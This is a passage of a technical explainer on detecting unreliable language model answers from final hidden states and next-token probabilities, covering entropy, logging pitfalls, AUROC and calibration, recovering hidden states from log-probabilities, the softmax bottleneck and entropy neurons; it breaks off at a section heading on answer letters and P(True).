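# Detecting unreliable language model outputs from the final hidden state and next-token probabilities

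## How a decoder produces the two signals and how they are recorded

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, then picks one and appends it. The part of the network that does this is the decoder. In nearly all current models it is a transformer, a deep stack of similar layers, each passing vectors to the next. No step checks whether the resulting statement is true, so wrong answers read as fluently as right ones. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the numbers the network computes as it generates text.

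At each token, the network produces a final hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers at the end of the network, and uses it to compute the next-token distribution, a list of probabilities. Both can be recorded. A detector turns one or both into an error score, which should be higher when the answer is wrong.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers, "The capital of France is Lyon." The answer is wrong, but it is grammatical, addresses the question, and names a French city. What did the model compute just before it wrote "Lyon", and would any of it have revealed the mistake?

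### One generation step

Just before the mistake, the text consists of the question and the words "The capital of France is". The model looks up a vector for each token in a table. Each layer in turn then updates each token's vector, mixing in information from the tokens to its left. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. The model predicts the next word from the last position, here "is".

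The last layer outputs the pre-normalization state at that position. The model then applies a final normalization to produce the final hidden state. In most current models, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but a simplified pre-normalization state might be (20, 10). Its root mean square is about 15.8, so the division gives (1.26, 0.63). Learned weights of about 1.58 then give a final hidden state of (2, 1).

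To get from the vector to words the model uses the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row with the final hidden state, entry by entry, and adding up gives that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. With *h* for the final hidden state, *W* for the unembedding matrix and *z* for the logits:

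*z* = *W h*,  *p*(v) = exp(*z*ᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ)

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, call the matrix the "LM head" and observe that even architectures with very different internals end in one linear map and a softmax. The full calculation for a vocabulary of four tokens is below.

| Token | Row of the matrix | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.66 | −0.41 |
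| Lyon | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.24 | −1.41 |
| the | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.09 | −2.41 |
| banana | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.004 | −5.41 |

Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, which here is "Paris". Under sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and about one time in four it draws "Lyon". The token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. It is −1.41 for "Lyon" and would have been −0.41 for "Paris", so in this case the mistake shows up as a lower log-probability.

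Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*(v) ln *p*(v), measures how widely the distribution is spread. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and for four tokens it cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The distribution in the table has an entropy of about 0.86 nats. Unlike the log-probability, entropy does not depend on which token the model draws. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) feeds both numbers into its detector for roughly this reason, since the log-probability describes the tokens the model chose and the entropy takes the alternatives into account. Any error score computed only from such probabilities, without using hidden states, is an output-level signal. An answer of many tokens yields a series of these numbers, which can be combined into one score in several ways.

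The trace can also be missing. Had the final hidden state been (4, −3), the same matrix would have given "Lyon" a probability of 0.95, with an entropy of 0.20, and the wrong answer would have looked safer than the right one does in the table. Real models make similar errors. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on FinQA, a benchmark of numerical questions about company filings, and compared answers with eight further samples each. Of the answers on which all eight samples agreed, 15 to 23% were wrong, depending on the model. Agreement between samples measures confidence differently from token probability, but here too nothing in the model's visible behaviour distinguishes these errors from correct answers.

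### Which state belongs to which token

The vector (2, 1) is the final hidden state at the position of "is", and the model used it to predict "Lyon". The model then feeds "Lyon" back in, runs it through all the layers and computes a new final hidden state at the position of "Lyon". It uses this new vector to predict the next token, perhaps a full stop. Either vector could be called "the hidden state of Lyon", so anyone who records states has to decide which one to keep.

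The predicting state is the same vector whether sampling then produces "Paris" or "Lyon", so a detector that uses only (2, 1) must give the right and wrong answers the same score. It can estimate the risk at this point in the text. The state after the model processes "Lyon" depends on that word, so a detector that uses this state can in principle respond to the mistake itself. Wang's experiments include both approaches. One probe (a small classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states) uses the state at the last token of the prompt, before any answer token exists, while the main probe averages the states over all the tokens of the answer.

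The same indexing error makes the recorded probabilities wrong. The distribution at the position of "Lyon" is for the next token, the full stop, which is usually easy to predict at the end of a short sentence. Someone who reads the row one position too late will record high confidence for a word the model was unsure about, and no error message will appear.

Published descriptions are sometimes ambiguous about which state was recorded. Tong and colleagues write theirs as a function of the token *x*ₜ given the tokens before it, which could mean either the state that predicted *x*ₜ or the state the model computed after reading it. Their log-probability and entropy are unambiguous because the formulas condition only on earlier tokens. They take the state from a middle layer, and Wang takes it from a layer two thirds of the way up, so neither detector reads the final hidden state in the strict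 sense.

### Recording while decoding, or afterwards

There are two ways to record these signals. The direct way is to save them as the model generates text. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the open-source code most researchers use for this, the generation function can return hidden states and logits along with the text. According to the library's reference page, *Utilities for Generation*, the function returns the states as one group per generated token, with one tensor per layer in each group, and the logits as one tensor per generated token, covering the full vocabulary. The first group of states spans the entire prompt, because the model must process the prompt before generating anything. Its last position holds the state that predicted the first token of the answer. Later groups normally hold a single position.

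Direct recording misses the hidden state at the last token, because the model stops after generating that token and never processes it. The missing vector hardly affects an average over a few hundred positions. But a probe that uses only the last token's state needs an extra step to get its input, unless the last token is an end marker and the probe uses the token before it.

The other way is to let the model finish, and then run the finished text through it once more:

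1. Keep the exact token numbers of prompt and answer, including the system prompt and any formatting markers. Turning the tokens into text and back can split the words differently.
2. Run the whole sequence through the model in one pass, with the output of hidden states switched on.
3. If the answer starts at position *n*, read the log-probability of its first token from the logits at position *n* − 1, and carry on with the same offset to the end.
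4. For the states, take position *n* − 1 for the vector that predicted the first token or position *n* for the vector after reading it, and write down which.

Wang used this method to collect the training data and explains why it works. In a causal decoder, the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, because the attention mechanism, which carries information between positions, blocks every connection to later tokens. In the rerun, "Lyon" follows "is", but no information flows back from it, so the state at "is" comes out as (2, 1), as it did during generation. This reasoning does not apply to models such as BERT, in which attention connects every position to the whole text.

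Rounding keeps the match from being exact. During generation, the hardware processes one new position at a time; in the rerun, it processes hundreds at once and adds up the same products in a different order. With 16-bit numbers, this changes the rounding slightly, so the last digits of the states and logits differ. This is normally harmless for an average over an answer, but it can flip the order of two tokens whose logits are nearly tied, which is a good reason to keep the original tokens and never regenerate them. Comparing the log-probabilities from both routes on a few dozen answers will expose coarser mistakes, such as a shifted position or a missing system prompt, because these cause much larger differences than rounding does.

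### What a library returns as the "last hidden state"

When asked for hidden states, a model in Transformers returns a list containing the token vectors that enter the first layer, followed by one entry per layer. GPT-2, which has 12 layers, returns 13 entries. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* (library version 5.10) warns that the last entry, the obvious choice for the final hidden state, does not always equal the separate output named `last_hidden_state`, because some models apply normalization or other processing before returning that output. The output class for models that generate text has fields for the logits and the list of states, but not for `last_hidden_state`.

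In the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a GPT-2 user asked whether the thirteenth vector comes from before or after the model's final normalization. Newer versions collect the states automatically. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes hooks that record the output of each decoder block, while the model returns its `last_hidden_state` separately. That description alone does not establish whether the last entry in the list comes from before or after the final normalization. NVIDIA's *model output utils* provides a helper function because some custom models store a single tensor where the library's users expect a list. Code that selects the last element of that tensor gets the last text in the batch instead of the last layer, without raising an error.

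Confusing the two vectors is no small matter in the toy example. Multiply the pre-normalization state (20, 10) by the unembedding matrix and the logits become 30, 20, 10 and −20. "Paris" then gets a probability of 0.99995 where the model had 0.66. The same multiplication is also the remedy, because it gives a test that works whatever the documentation leaves open: take the recorded vector, multiply it by the unembedding matrix, and compare with the raw logits that the model returned for the same position. If the two agree, the vector is the final hidden state. If they agree only after the final normalization, it is the pre-normalization state. (A few models also cap or rescale their logits after the multiplication, and then the test has to include that step.)

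### Raw and adjusted probabilities

Most systems adjust the next-token distribution before choosing a token. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant, which sharpens the distribution if the constant is below one and flattens it if the constant is above one. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least *p*. Each of these adjustments changes the probabilities a detector would use.

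Wang drew the eight further samples with temperature 0.7, top-k 20 and top-p 0.8. In the Paris table, this temperature raises "Paris" to 0.77 and lowers "Lyon" to 0.18. Top-k has no effect because the table has only four tokens, and top-p removes "the" and "banana", leaving "Paris" at 0.81 and "Lyon" at 0.19. The entropy drops from 0.86 to 0.49, and the log-probability of "Lyon" drops from −1.41 to −1.64, while the model's final hidden state is still (2, 1). This token would look much safer than before under a threshold set on raw entropies, although only the sampling settings have changed.

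Raw values are therefore the better record for error detection, and a study should state which kind it used. Transformers offers both under easily confused names, with `logits` for the unprocessed values and `scores` for the processed ones. A code example in the forum thread *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied* saves both in a single run. In vLLM, an open-source engine for serving models at high speed, a setting controls which kind is returned. Its developers changed the "processed" option to return the values after all adjustments, including temperature, top-k and top-p. An undated reply in the thread *How to get probs directly* describes vLLM V1 as returning values from the raw output. Because this behaviour changes between versions, a study should also record the version number.

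### Storage and access

Few systems keep everything, and the reason is size. The default configuration that Hugging Face lists for Llama 2, an open model from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Assume 16 bits per number for states and logits, 32 bits for log-probabilities and token numbers, a network of 32 layers, and an answer of 400 tokens, the most that Wang allowed:

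| Record | Per token | Per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the written token | 4 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| The 20 most probable tokens with log-probabilities | 160 bytes | 64 KB |
| Final hidden state | 8 KB | 3.3 MB |
| All logits | 64 KB | 26 MB |
| Hidden states of all layers | 270 KB | 108 MB |

For a million answers, the last row of the table comes to about 108 terabytes. The final hidden state takes about an eighth of the space of the raw logits, and anyone who has it and one copy of the unembedding matrix can recompute all of them later. Larger vocabularies widen the gap. Godey and Artzi trained models with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a ratio of twelve to one. Averaging the states over an answer, as Wang's main probe does, reduces storage to a single 8 KB vector but loses the information about where in the answer something went wrong.

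Logging only the top few tokens takes far less storage still, and it preserves the token log-probability as long as the record always includes the token that the model wrote, but it does not preserve the entropy. For example, a log might hold only "Paris" at 0.66 and "Lyon" at 0.24, leaving out about 0.09 of the probability. The entropy is 0.84 nats if the missing probability is all on one token, and 1.82 nats if it is spread evenly over the rest of a 32,000-token vocabulary. Entropy scores computed from a truncated log are therefore approximations, and they are least accurate when the distribution is broad.

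Storage is a choice for whoever runs the model. Everyone else depends on what the operator exposes, and there are three levels of access.

With *text only* access, an outsider sees neither signal. The usual substitute is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree, which takes eight extra generations per question in Wang's set-up. An outsider can also run the text through a different, open model, but the resulting signals come from that model, not the one that wrote the answer.

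A user with access to *log-probabilities* can compute output-level signals, exactly for the written tokens and approximately for entropy. Wang calls these scores a free byproduct of decoding. Commercial providers differ in whether they return them and for how many tokens. vLLM has separate record types for generated tokens and prompt tokens, and the prompt type lets a user score a finished text by submitting it as a prompt.

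With *hidden states*, a user can train probes and compute everything that the lower levels allow. Access to these states requires control over the machine that runs the model, so Wang limits the method to self-hosted models. Even on such a machine, the software can still limit access. An undated reply in the thread *Customized Model Generation Verification* explains that vLLM did not return each layer's states by default because its designers had optimized it for speed, and recommends Transformers instead.

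### Ranking errors and stating probabilities

We can judge any error score by whether it ranks wrong answers above right ones and, if the score is a probability, by whether that probability is correct. A score can do very well on one of these tests and fail the other.

The usual measure for ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two wrong answers have error scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

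AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. This makes scores comparable across tests, but it means that AUROC does not show what share of the answers a detector flags are actually wrong, which a user would notice at once. In the data of Tong and colleagues, Qwen3-14B gave unsupported answers to 8.6% of questions from the SQuAD benchmark when the prompt included the relevant passage, and to 74.7% when it did not. If a detector caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers in both cases, about 27% of the answers it flagged would be errors with the passage, and about 92% without it.

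AUROC also depends on how a study decides which answers are wrong, so the AUROCs from Wang and from Tong and colleagues do not measure quite the same thing. Wang used a program to grade numerical answers against a key, allowing a 2% tolerance and several unit conventions, and estimates that 4 to 6% of the labels are still mistaken. Tong and colleagues had the model that wrote the answers judge them against reference answers, by a majority of three votes, and checked the resulting detector on 300 examples with human labels. They define a hallucination as an answer that the context, the reference answer or factual knowledge contradicts or fails to support.

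A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. If it gives 100 answers with 70% confidence each and 70 are correct, it is calibrated at that level; if 50 are correct, it is overconfident. Calibration is defined over groups of answers because a single answer, which is either right or wrong, cannot show that 70% was the proper figure.

Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to each of 50 correct answers and 95% to each of 50 wrong ones. If the error score is one minus the confidence, every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the model is badly calibrated, because its average confidence is 97% and only half of its answers are correct. Conversely, a model that gives 70% confidence to all of its answers and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the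 same score.

Which property matters depends on the use. Someone with enough reviewers to check a fifth of all answers, a case that Wang works through, needs only the ranking, because they can sort the answers by error score and review from the top. A rule that releases an answer without review whenever its confidence exceeds 95% depends on the confidence value itself. With the model just described, this rule would release the 50 correct answers, but a 90% threshold would also release all 50 wrong ones. Tong and colleagues say explicitly that their detector is built for sorting. Its output lies between zero and one, but they do not present it as a calibrated probability.

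## What the output layer allows each signal to carry

The next-token distribution contains no information that the final hidden state lacks, because the model computes it from the hidden state with a fixed formula and unembedding matrix. With unlimited training data, the best detector that uses the hidden state must do at least as well as the best one that uses the distribution. The hidden-state detector can do better only if the formula discards something useful, and in most models it discards very little.

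### Recovering the state from log-probabilities

In the difference between two log-probabilities, the total that the softmax divides by cancels, which leaves only the two tokens' rows of the matrix and the state:

log *p*(v) − log *p*(u) = (*w*ᵥ − *w*ᵤ) · *h*

In the Paris example, the row for "Paris" minus the row for "Lyon" is (0, 1), so the difference between their log-probabilities, −0.41 and −1.41, equals the second entry of the state. That entry is 1. The row for "Lyon" minus the row for "banana" is (2, 0), so the difference between their log-probabilities, 4, is twice the first entry. The first entry is therefore 2, and the recovered state is (2, 1).

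*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) gives the general theorem. For a hidden state with *D* entries, subtracting a fixed reference token's log-probability from those of *D* other tokens gives *D* differences that are a linear transformation of the state. If that transformation has full rank, the differences contain all the information in the state. Someone without the output matrix can still recover the state up to an unknown linear map, which is enough to train a linear classifier.

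Recovering the state requires at least one more log-probability than the state has entries. A state of 4,096 numbers requires 4,097 log-probabilities, whereas a log of the top 20 tokens gives 19 equations. Moving the state in any direction must also change the probabilities. If some direction changes no logit, the matrix lacks full column rank, and the state's component in that direction cannot be recovered from the output. The same is true of a direction that raises all logits equally, because equal shifts don't change the softmax probabilities. Suppose every row in the Paris table had a third entry of 1. The states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) would then give logits of 3, 2, 1, −2 and 8, 7, 6, 3, but the same probabilities.

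Recovering the hidden state's component along a direction means dividing by that direction's effect on the logits, which magnifies rounding errors when the effect is small. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found about a dozen directions with such small effects among the 768 in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The condition is mathematically satisfied for these directions but nearly fails in practice.

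For the rest, the reversal works well in real models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses it to identify which model produced a given set of log-probabilities. The final normalization gives every vector the same length before the learned weights stretch it, so undoing the output layer correctly should return vectors of that length. In tests with Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT oss, a single generation step was enough to identify the model. Undoing the right model's output layer always gave the closest match to the required length, by several orders of magnitude.

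Log-probabilities are computed after normalization, so they cannot restore the information it removes. The pre-normalization states (20, 10) and (40, 20) both become (2, 1), which loses the vector's length except for a faint trace left by a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, the variant in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the entries. A probe on the pre-normalization state therefore has access to the length, and with LayerNorm also the mean, which a probe on the final hidden state lacks.

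### Why a probe can still beat entropy

A probe at the last layer can outperform entropy mainly because entropy reduces tens of thousands of probabilities to one number. Changing the state from (2, 1) to (1, 2) leaves the probability of "Paris" at 0.66 and raises the entropy only from 0.86 to 0.89 nats, so the two states look about equally risky by either measure. But the second most likely token is "Lyon" in the first state and "the" in the second, and "the" could be the start of "the city of Paris". A probe can separate the two cases, and so can a classifier that uses the whole distribution.

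For linear probes, which multiply each entry by a weight and add the results, the equivalence is exact. A probe that computes half the first entry minus the second gives 0 for the state (2, 1). A quarter of the Lyon–banana difference minus the Paris–Lyon difference also gives 0, and the two formulas agree for every other state. So if a probe on the final hidden state beats entropy, that alone is not evidence that the state contains information missing from the output. The fair comparison would be with a classifier trained on the log-probabilities of thousands of tokens. Entropy has one practical advantage over both because it needs no labelled answers.

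This analysis does not cover earlier layers. The network computes the final vector from earlier ones, and training rewards information in that final vector only if it helps predict the next token. A middle layer might separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later layers might drop the distinction once it no longer affects the prediction. The probes of Wang and of Tong and colleagues read such earlier layers. The gains that researchers have measured from hidden states are empirical results, separate from this analysis.

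*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two different texts produce the same set of last-layer vectors. The vectors of all positions together therefore determine the text, and the model can recompute every layer from it, so strictly speaking no information is lost. But a probe usually reads only one vector or an average, and it cannot rerun the network. An earlier layer gives the probe information in a form it can extract with a few weights.

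### The softmax bottleneck

The output formula also limits which distributions a model can produce at all. In the Paris example, the following holds for every possible state:

log *p*(Paris) = log *p*(the) + ½ [log *p*(Lyon) − log *p*(banana)]

Whenever "Lyon" and "banana" are equally likely, "Paris" and "the" must be equally likely too, whatever the text. The four probabilities must sum to one, so controlling them independently would take three numbers, and two are not enough.

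*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai et al., 2017) derives the general limit that the hidden state's size places on the distributions a model can produce. The true log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with one row per context and one column per token. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. The model's logits form a table of the same shape, but its rank cannot exceed *d*, the number of entries in the hidden state. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row doesn't change the softmax output, so the two tables' ranks can differ by one even when the model's distributions are correct. If *d* is smaller than the true rank minus one, the model must give a wrong distribution in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

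Yang and colleagues hypothesize that natural language has such a high rank, but they concede that this is difficult to prove rigorously because nobody has the true probabilities. They support the hypothesis by pointing out that the next word depends strongly on context. For example, "north" often precedes "Korea" in news about international politics but rarely does in a textbook on American history. They also built recurrent networks that average several softmax distributions, which lifts the limit. On Penn Treebank, a standard test of the time, this reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 58.8 to 55.97 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement fits the hypothesis, although averaging distributions changes more about a model than its rank.

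Godey and Artzi prove that a hidden state of only two entries is enough for a model to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The bottleneck's limit on what a model can express is therefore a weak explanation for confident mistakes. They do find a problem in training. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen3, 95 to 99% of the error signal's magnitude is lost as it passes back through the output layer to the rest of the network. To separate what a model can express from what it can learn, they trained transformers with hidden states of 576 numbers on an invented language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A perfect solution exists for any vocabulary, but learning became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols, until no learning rate they tried led to proper convergence. A model may therefore produce a wrong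 distribution because it never learned the right one, even though it could have expressed it.

### What log-probabilities reveal about a closed model

Because a model's outputs vary in only *d* independent ways, an outsider can measure *d*. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) measured it for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The method is to collect the log-probabilities of every next token for many different prompts, subtract each prompt's average, and count how many of the resulting vectors are linearly independent. The count stops rising at *d*. On open Pythia models with known hidden sizes of 512 to 1,024, it stopped at the known size.

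The interface returned only the few most probable tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose. Users could therefore push a few tokens at a time into the visible list, subtract the bonus afterwards, and repeat until they had covered the whole vocabulary. Nearly 6,000 distributions collected this way spanned between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. The published figure of about 4,096 is a guess based on that measurement, since designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the count.

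For error detection, access to log-probabilities is therefore less distinct from access to hidden states than it seems. In principle, an outsider could use log-probabilities to recover a closed model's final hidden state up to a linear map, then train a probe on it. But this would be prohibitively expensive. Mapping the model's output space is expensive in itself, and after that, each new distribution still takes about 800 calls by the 2024 estimate, or 320,000 calls for a 400-token answer. A provider can also block the method by no longer letting users adjust logits.

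Estimating the entropy takes far fewer logits than recovering the hidden state. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports that logits beyond the top few hundred decrease roughly linearly with the logarithm of their rank. Keeping the top 500 logits exactly, at most 1% of the vocabulary, and describing the rest with two fitted numbers reproduced the distribution closely. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.008 across four model families. The fitted line gives the size of each remaining logit but not the token it belongs to. Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which logit, so it can still be estimated, though the published figure measures divergence and not the error in entropy. Recovering a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would take more than 500 logits.

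### Wording, facts and learned falsehoods

Neither signal measures truth, even when recorded in full. Training adjusts a model to predict the next token of existing text. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each token comes next in that text, which is why calibrated probabilities can emerge. No term in the loss depends on whether a sentence is true.

A spread distribution may mean that there are several good ways to continue. Suppose a model would answer the question about France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "the city of Paris" 40% of the time and "Lyon" 10% of the time. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94 nats. About a third of that, 0.33 nats, is uncertainty about the city, and the rest comes from the choice between two correct wordings. Splitting the total this way requires judging which answers mean the same thing, and this can't be determined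 from the probabilities alone. At a single token the split may not be possible yet, because "the" can still lead to "the city of Paris" or "the city of Lyon".

The opposite case, a wrong answer with low entropy, does more damage. Suppose that of the training sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is", 95% continue with "Sydney" and 5% with "Canberra". A model that learns this pattern perfectly gives the wrong city a probability of 0.95, the same as for the confident "Lyon" in the earlier example, but it has made no mistake by the standard of its training. An entropy threshold would accept the answer, and a stricter threshold would mostly flag harmless variation in wording.

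A probe on hidden states has a better chance of handling the wording problem, because it can learn from labelled examples that a split between "Paris" and "the" doesn't indicate an error. Detecting that "Sydney" is wrong is harder, because the probe needs some feature of the state that separates this answer from true facts that appeared just as consistently in the training text. Next-token training doesn't directly reward computing such a feature, though training on texts that discuss common misconceptions might reward it indirectly. We can't tell from the output layer whether the feature exists.

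### Neurons that change the entropy

Stolfo and colleagues looked in the last layer for what sets the entropy. Each neuron there adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation. In GPT-2 Small, a few of these neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons had to be useful in some other way. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons but had not explained how they worked.

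Entropy neurons work by adding to the state almost exclusively in the dozen directions that the unembedding matrix maps nearly to zero. This has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it makes the vector longer, so the final normalization shrinks the other components. Suppose the Paris example has a third coordinate that doesn't affect the logits, so that the state is (20, 10, 0) before normalization and (2, 1, 0) after. If a neuron adds 38.7 to the third coordinate, the vector doubles in length, the normalization divides by twice as much, and the final hidden state becomes (1, 0.5, 1.94). All logits halve, as they would at a sampling temperature of 2. Unlike temperature scaling, this happens inside the network, so the raw logits already include it.

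The network can also raise entropy by pushing the logits towards common words. Stolfo and colleagues use the term *token-frequency neurons* for neurons that adjust logits in proportion to each token's log-frequency. Suppose "the" is 100 times as frequent as each of the other three tokens, and a neuron adds a quarter of each token's log-frequency to its logit. The table compares the two mechanisms.

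| | Original | State halved | Frequency added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Lyon | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| the | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| banana | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| Odds of Paris against Lyon | 2.72 | 1.65 | 2.72 |

Halving the final hidden state keeps the ranking of the tokens but flattens the next-token distribution. Adding a component along the token-frequency direction moves "the" above "Lyon" and raises the entropy, but doesn't change the odds between "Lyon" and the other candidate city.

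To test the first mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how the loss changed. They then repeated this with the normalization's divisor frozen, which blocks any effect through the normalization. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. About 80% of the effect ran through the normalization in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% did in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, so other routes matter more in some model families.

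The study of token-frequency neurons mainly used Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. In that model, the next-token distribution tends to move closer to the word frequencies in the training text as its entropy rises. One neuron produced this shift by suppressing common words, the opposite of what the example in the table would suggest. On average, the model predicted common words more often than they occur, so suppressing them brought the distribution closer to the true frequencies.

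Repeated text produced the largest single effect. The researchers fed GPT-2 Small 100 tokens from a web page, followed by a copy of the same tokens. The model predicts the second copy much better because it can continue from the first. One entropy neuron became more active on the second copy, and when the researchers capped its activation at its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. They traced the increased activity to attention heads that detect repetition. When they prevented three of these heads from attending to anything but the first token, the neuron's activity dropped close to its level on the first copy. So this neuron keeps entropy higher on text that the model is predicting unusually well. This is a concern for anyone who applies one entropy threshold to all answers, because an answer that copies from a passage in the prompt is also repeated text.

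On ordinary text, removing the neuron's extra activity slightly lowered the loss where the model's prediction was right and raised it sharply where the model was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues describe the neuron as a hedge. Flattening any distribution would produce the same pattern, because it takes probability from the top token, which raises the loss slightly when that token is right and lowers it a lot when that token is badly wrong. Showing that the neuron tracks errors would require finding it more active before wrong predictions than before right ones of the same initial confidence. In these experiments, a prediction counts as right if it matches the next token of a web page. Stolfo and colleagues leave question answering to future work and call entropy a rough proxy for confidence.

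### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the normalization, removing it should stop them from working. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in each normalization step, which varies from token to token, with a constant. Replacing all the divisors at once destroys the model, so they did it in stages and retrained briefly between them. For comparison, they retrained a second copy for just as long with the normalization intact.

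Removing LayerNorm slightly reduced the models' quality. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats. The calibration error, the average gap between the probability of the predicted token and how often it was right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first value as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues also replaced the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages. In the original model, this lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, it changed neither, although the neurons still had the same large weights and pointed in nearly the same directions.

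This is good evidence for the mechanism, and it comes from a different group using a different kind of intervention. Replacing an activation with its average keeps the neuron's typical effect and removes only its variation from token to token, so the 0.1% measures how much that variation helps predict the next token in GPT-2 Medium. It helps very little, which fits poorly with the idea that the neuron is a finely tuned error sensor.

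The disabled neurons do not explain all of the overconfidence. In GPT-2 Small, switching off the top three in the retrained control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but a gap of about 2% in the loss remained. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models, entropy without LayerNorm was 2.381 nats, slightly above the retrained control's 2.358, and calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. The paper also reports that switching off three entropy neurons in the original XL had the opposite effect to the one in the smaller models. This is hard to follow because the paper describes the effect in XL as an increase in confidence, and the fall in entropy in GPT-2 Medium is also an increase in confidence.

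On three documents containing characters absent from the retraining text, the version of XL without LayerNorm gave some of the actual next tokens so little probability that the loss on a single token reached the millions. Ordinary losses are in the single digits. A final normalization prevents losses this large because it fixes the length of the hidden state, which limits how far the state can raise or lower a logit.

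Neither group tested a model newer than early 2024. Most later models use the same simpler normalization as Llama 2, so they can raise entropy in the same way, but results for Pythia and Gemma 2B show that the share of the effect that comes from this mechanism can differ by half between model families.

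## Do the probabilities match how often the model is right?

In the experiments on GPT-2 without LayerNorm, a prediction counted as right if it matched the next token of a web page. But for someone who asks a model a question, the probabilities should match how often its answers are correct. This is easiest to check on multiple-choice tests, because the whole answer is a single letter and its wording can't vary.

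### Expected calibration error

The prompt contains a question, a list of options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The next-token distribution at that point gives each letter a probability, and the largest of the four is the model's confidence. After many questions, the experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

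ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here is the calculation for 100 invented answers in three bins.

| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.075. With a single bin it would be 0.035, because the model's underconfidence in the last group would partly cancel its overconfidence in the other two. The same cancellation can happen inside any bin, so the ECE depends on how the experimenter chooses the bins.

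Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on which probabilities it includes. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) distinguishes confidence ECE, which uses only the probability of the most probable option, from class-wise ECE, which uses the probability of every option. Published ECEs are comparable only if they use the same version.

### Answer letters and P(True), 2022

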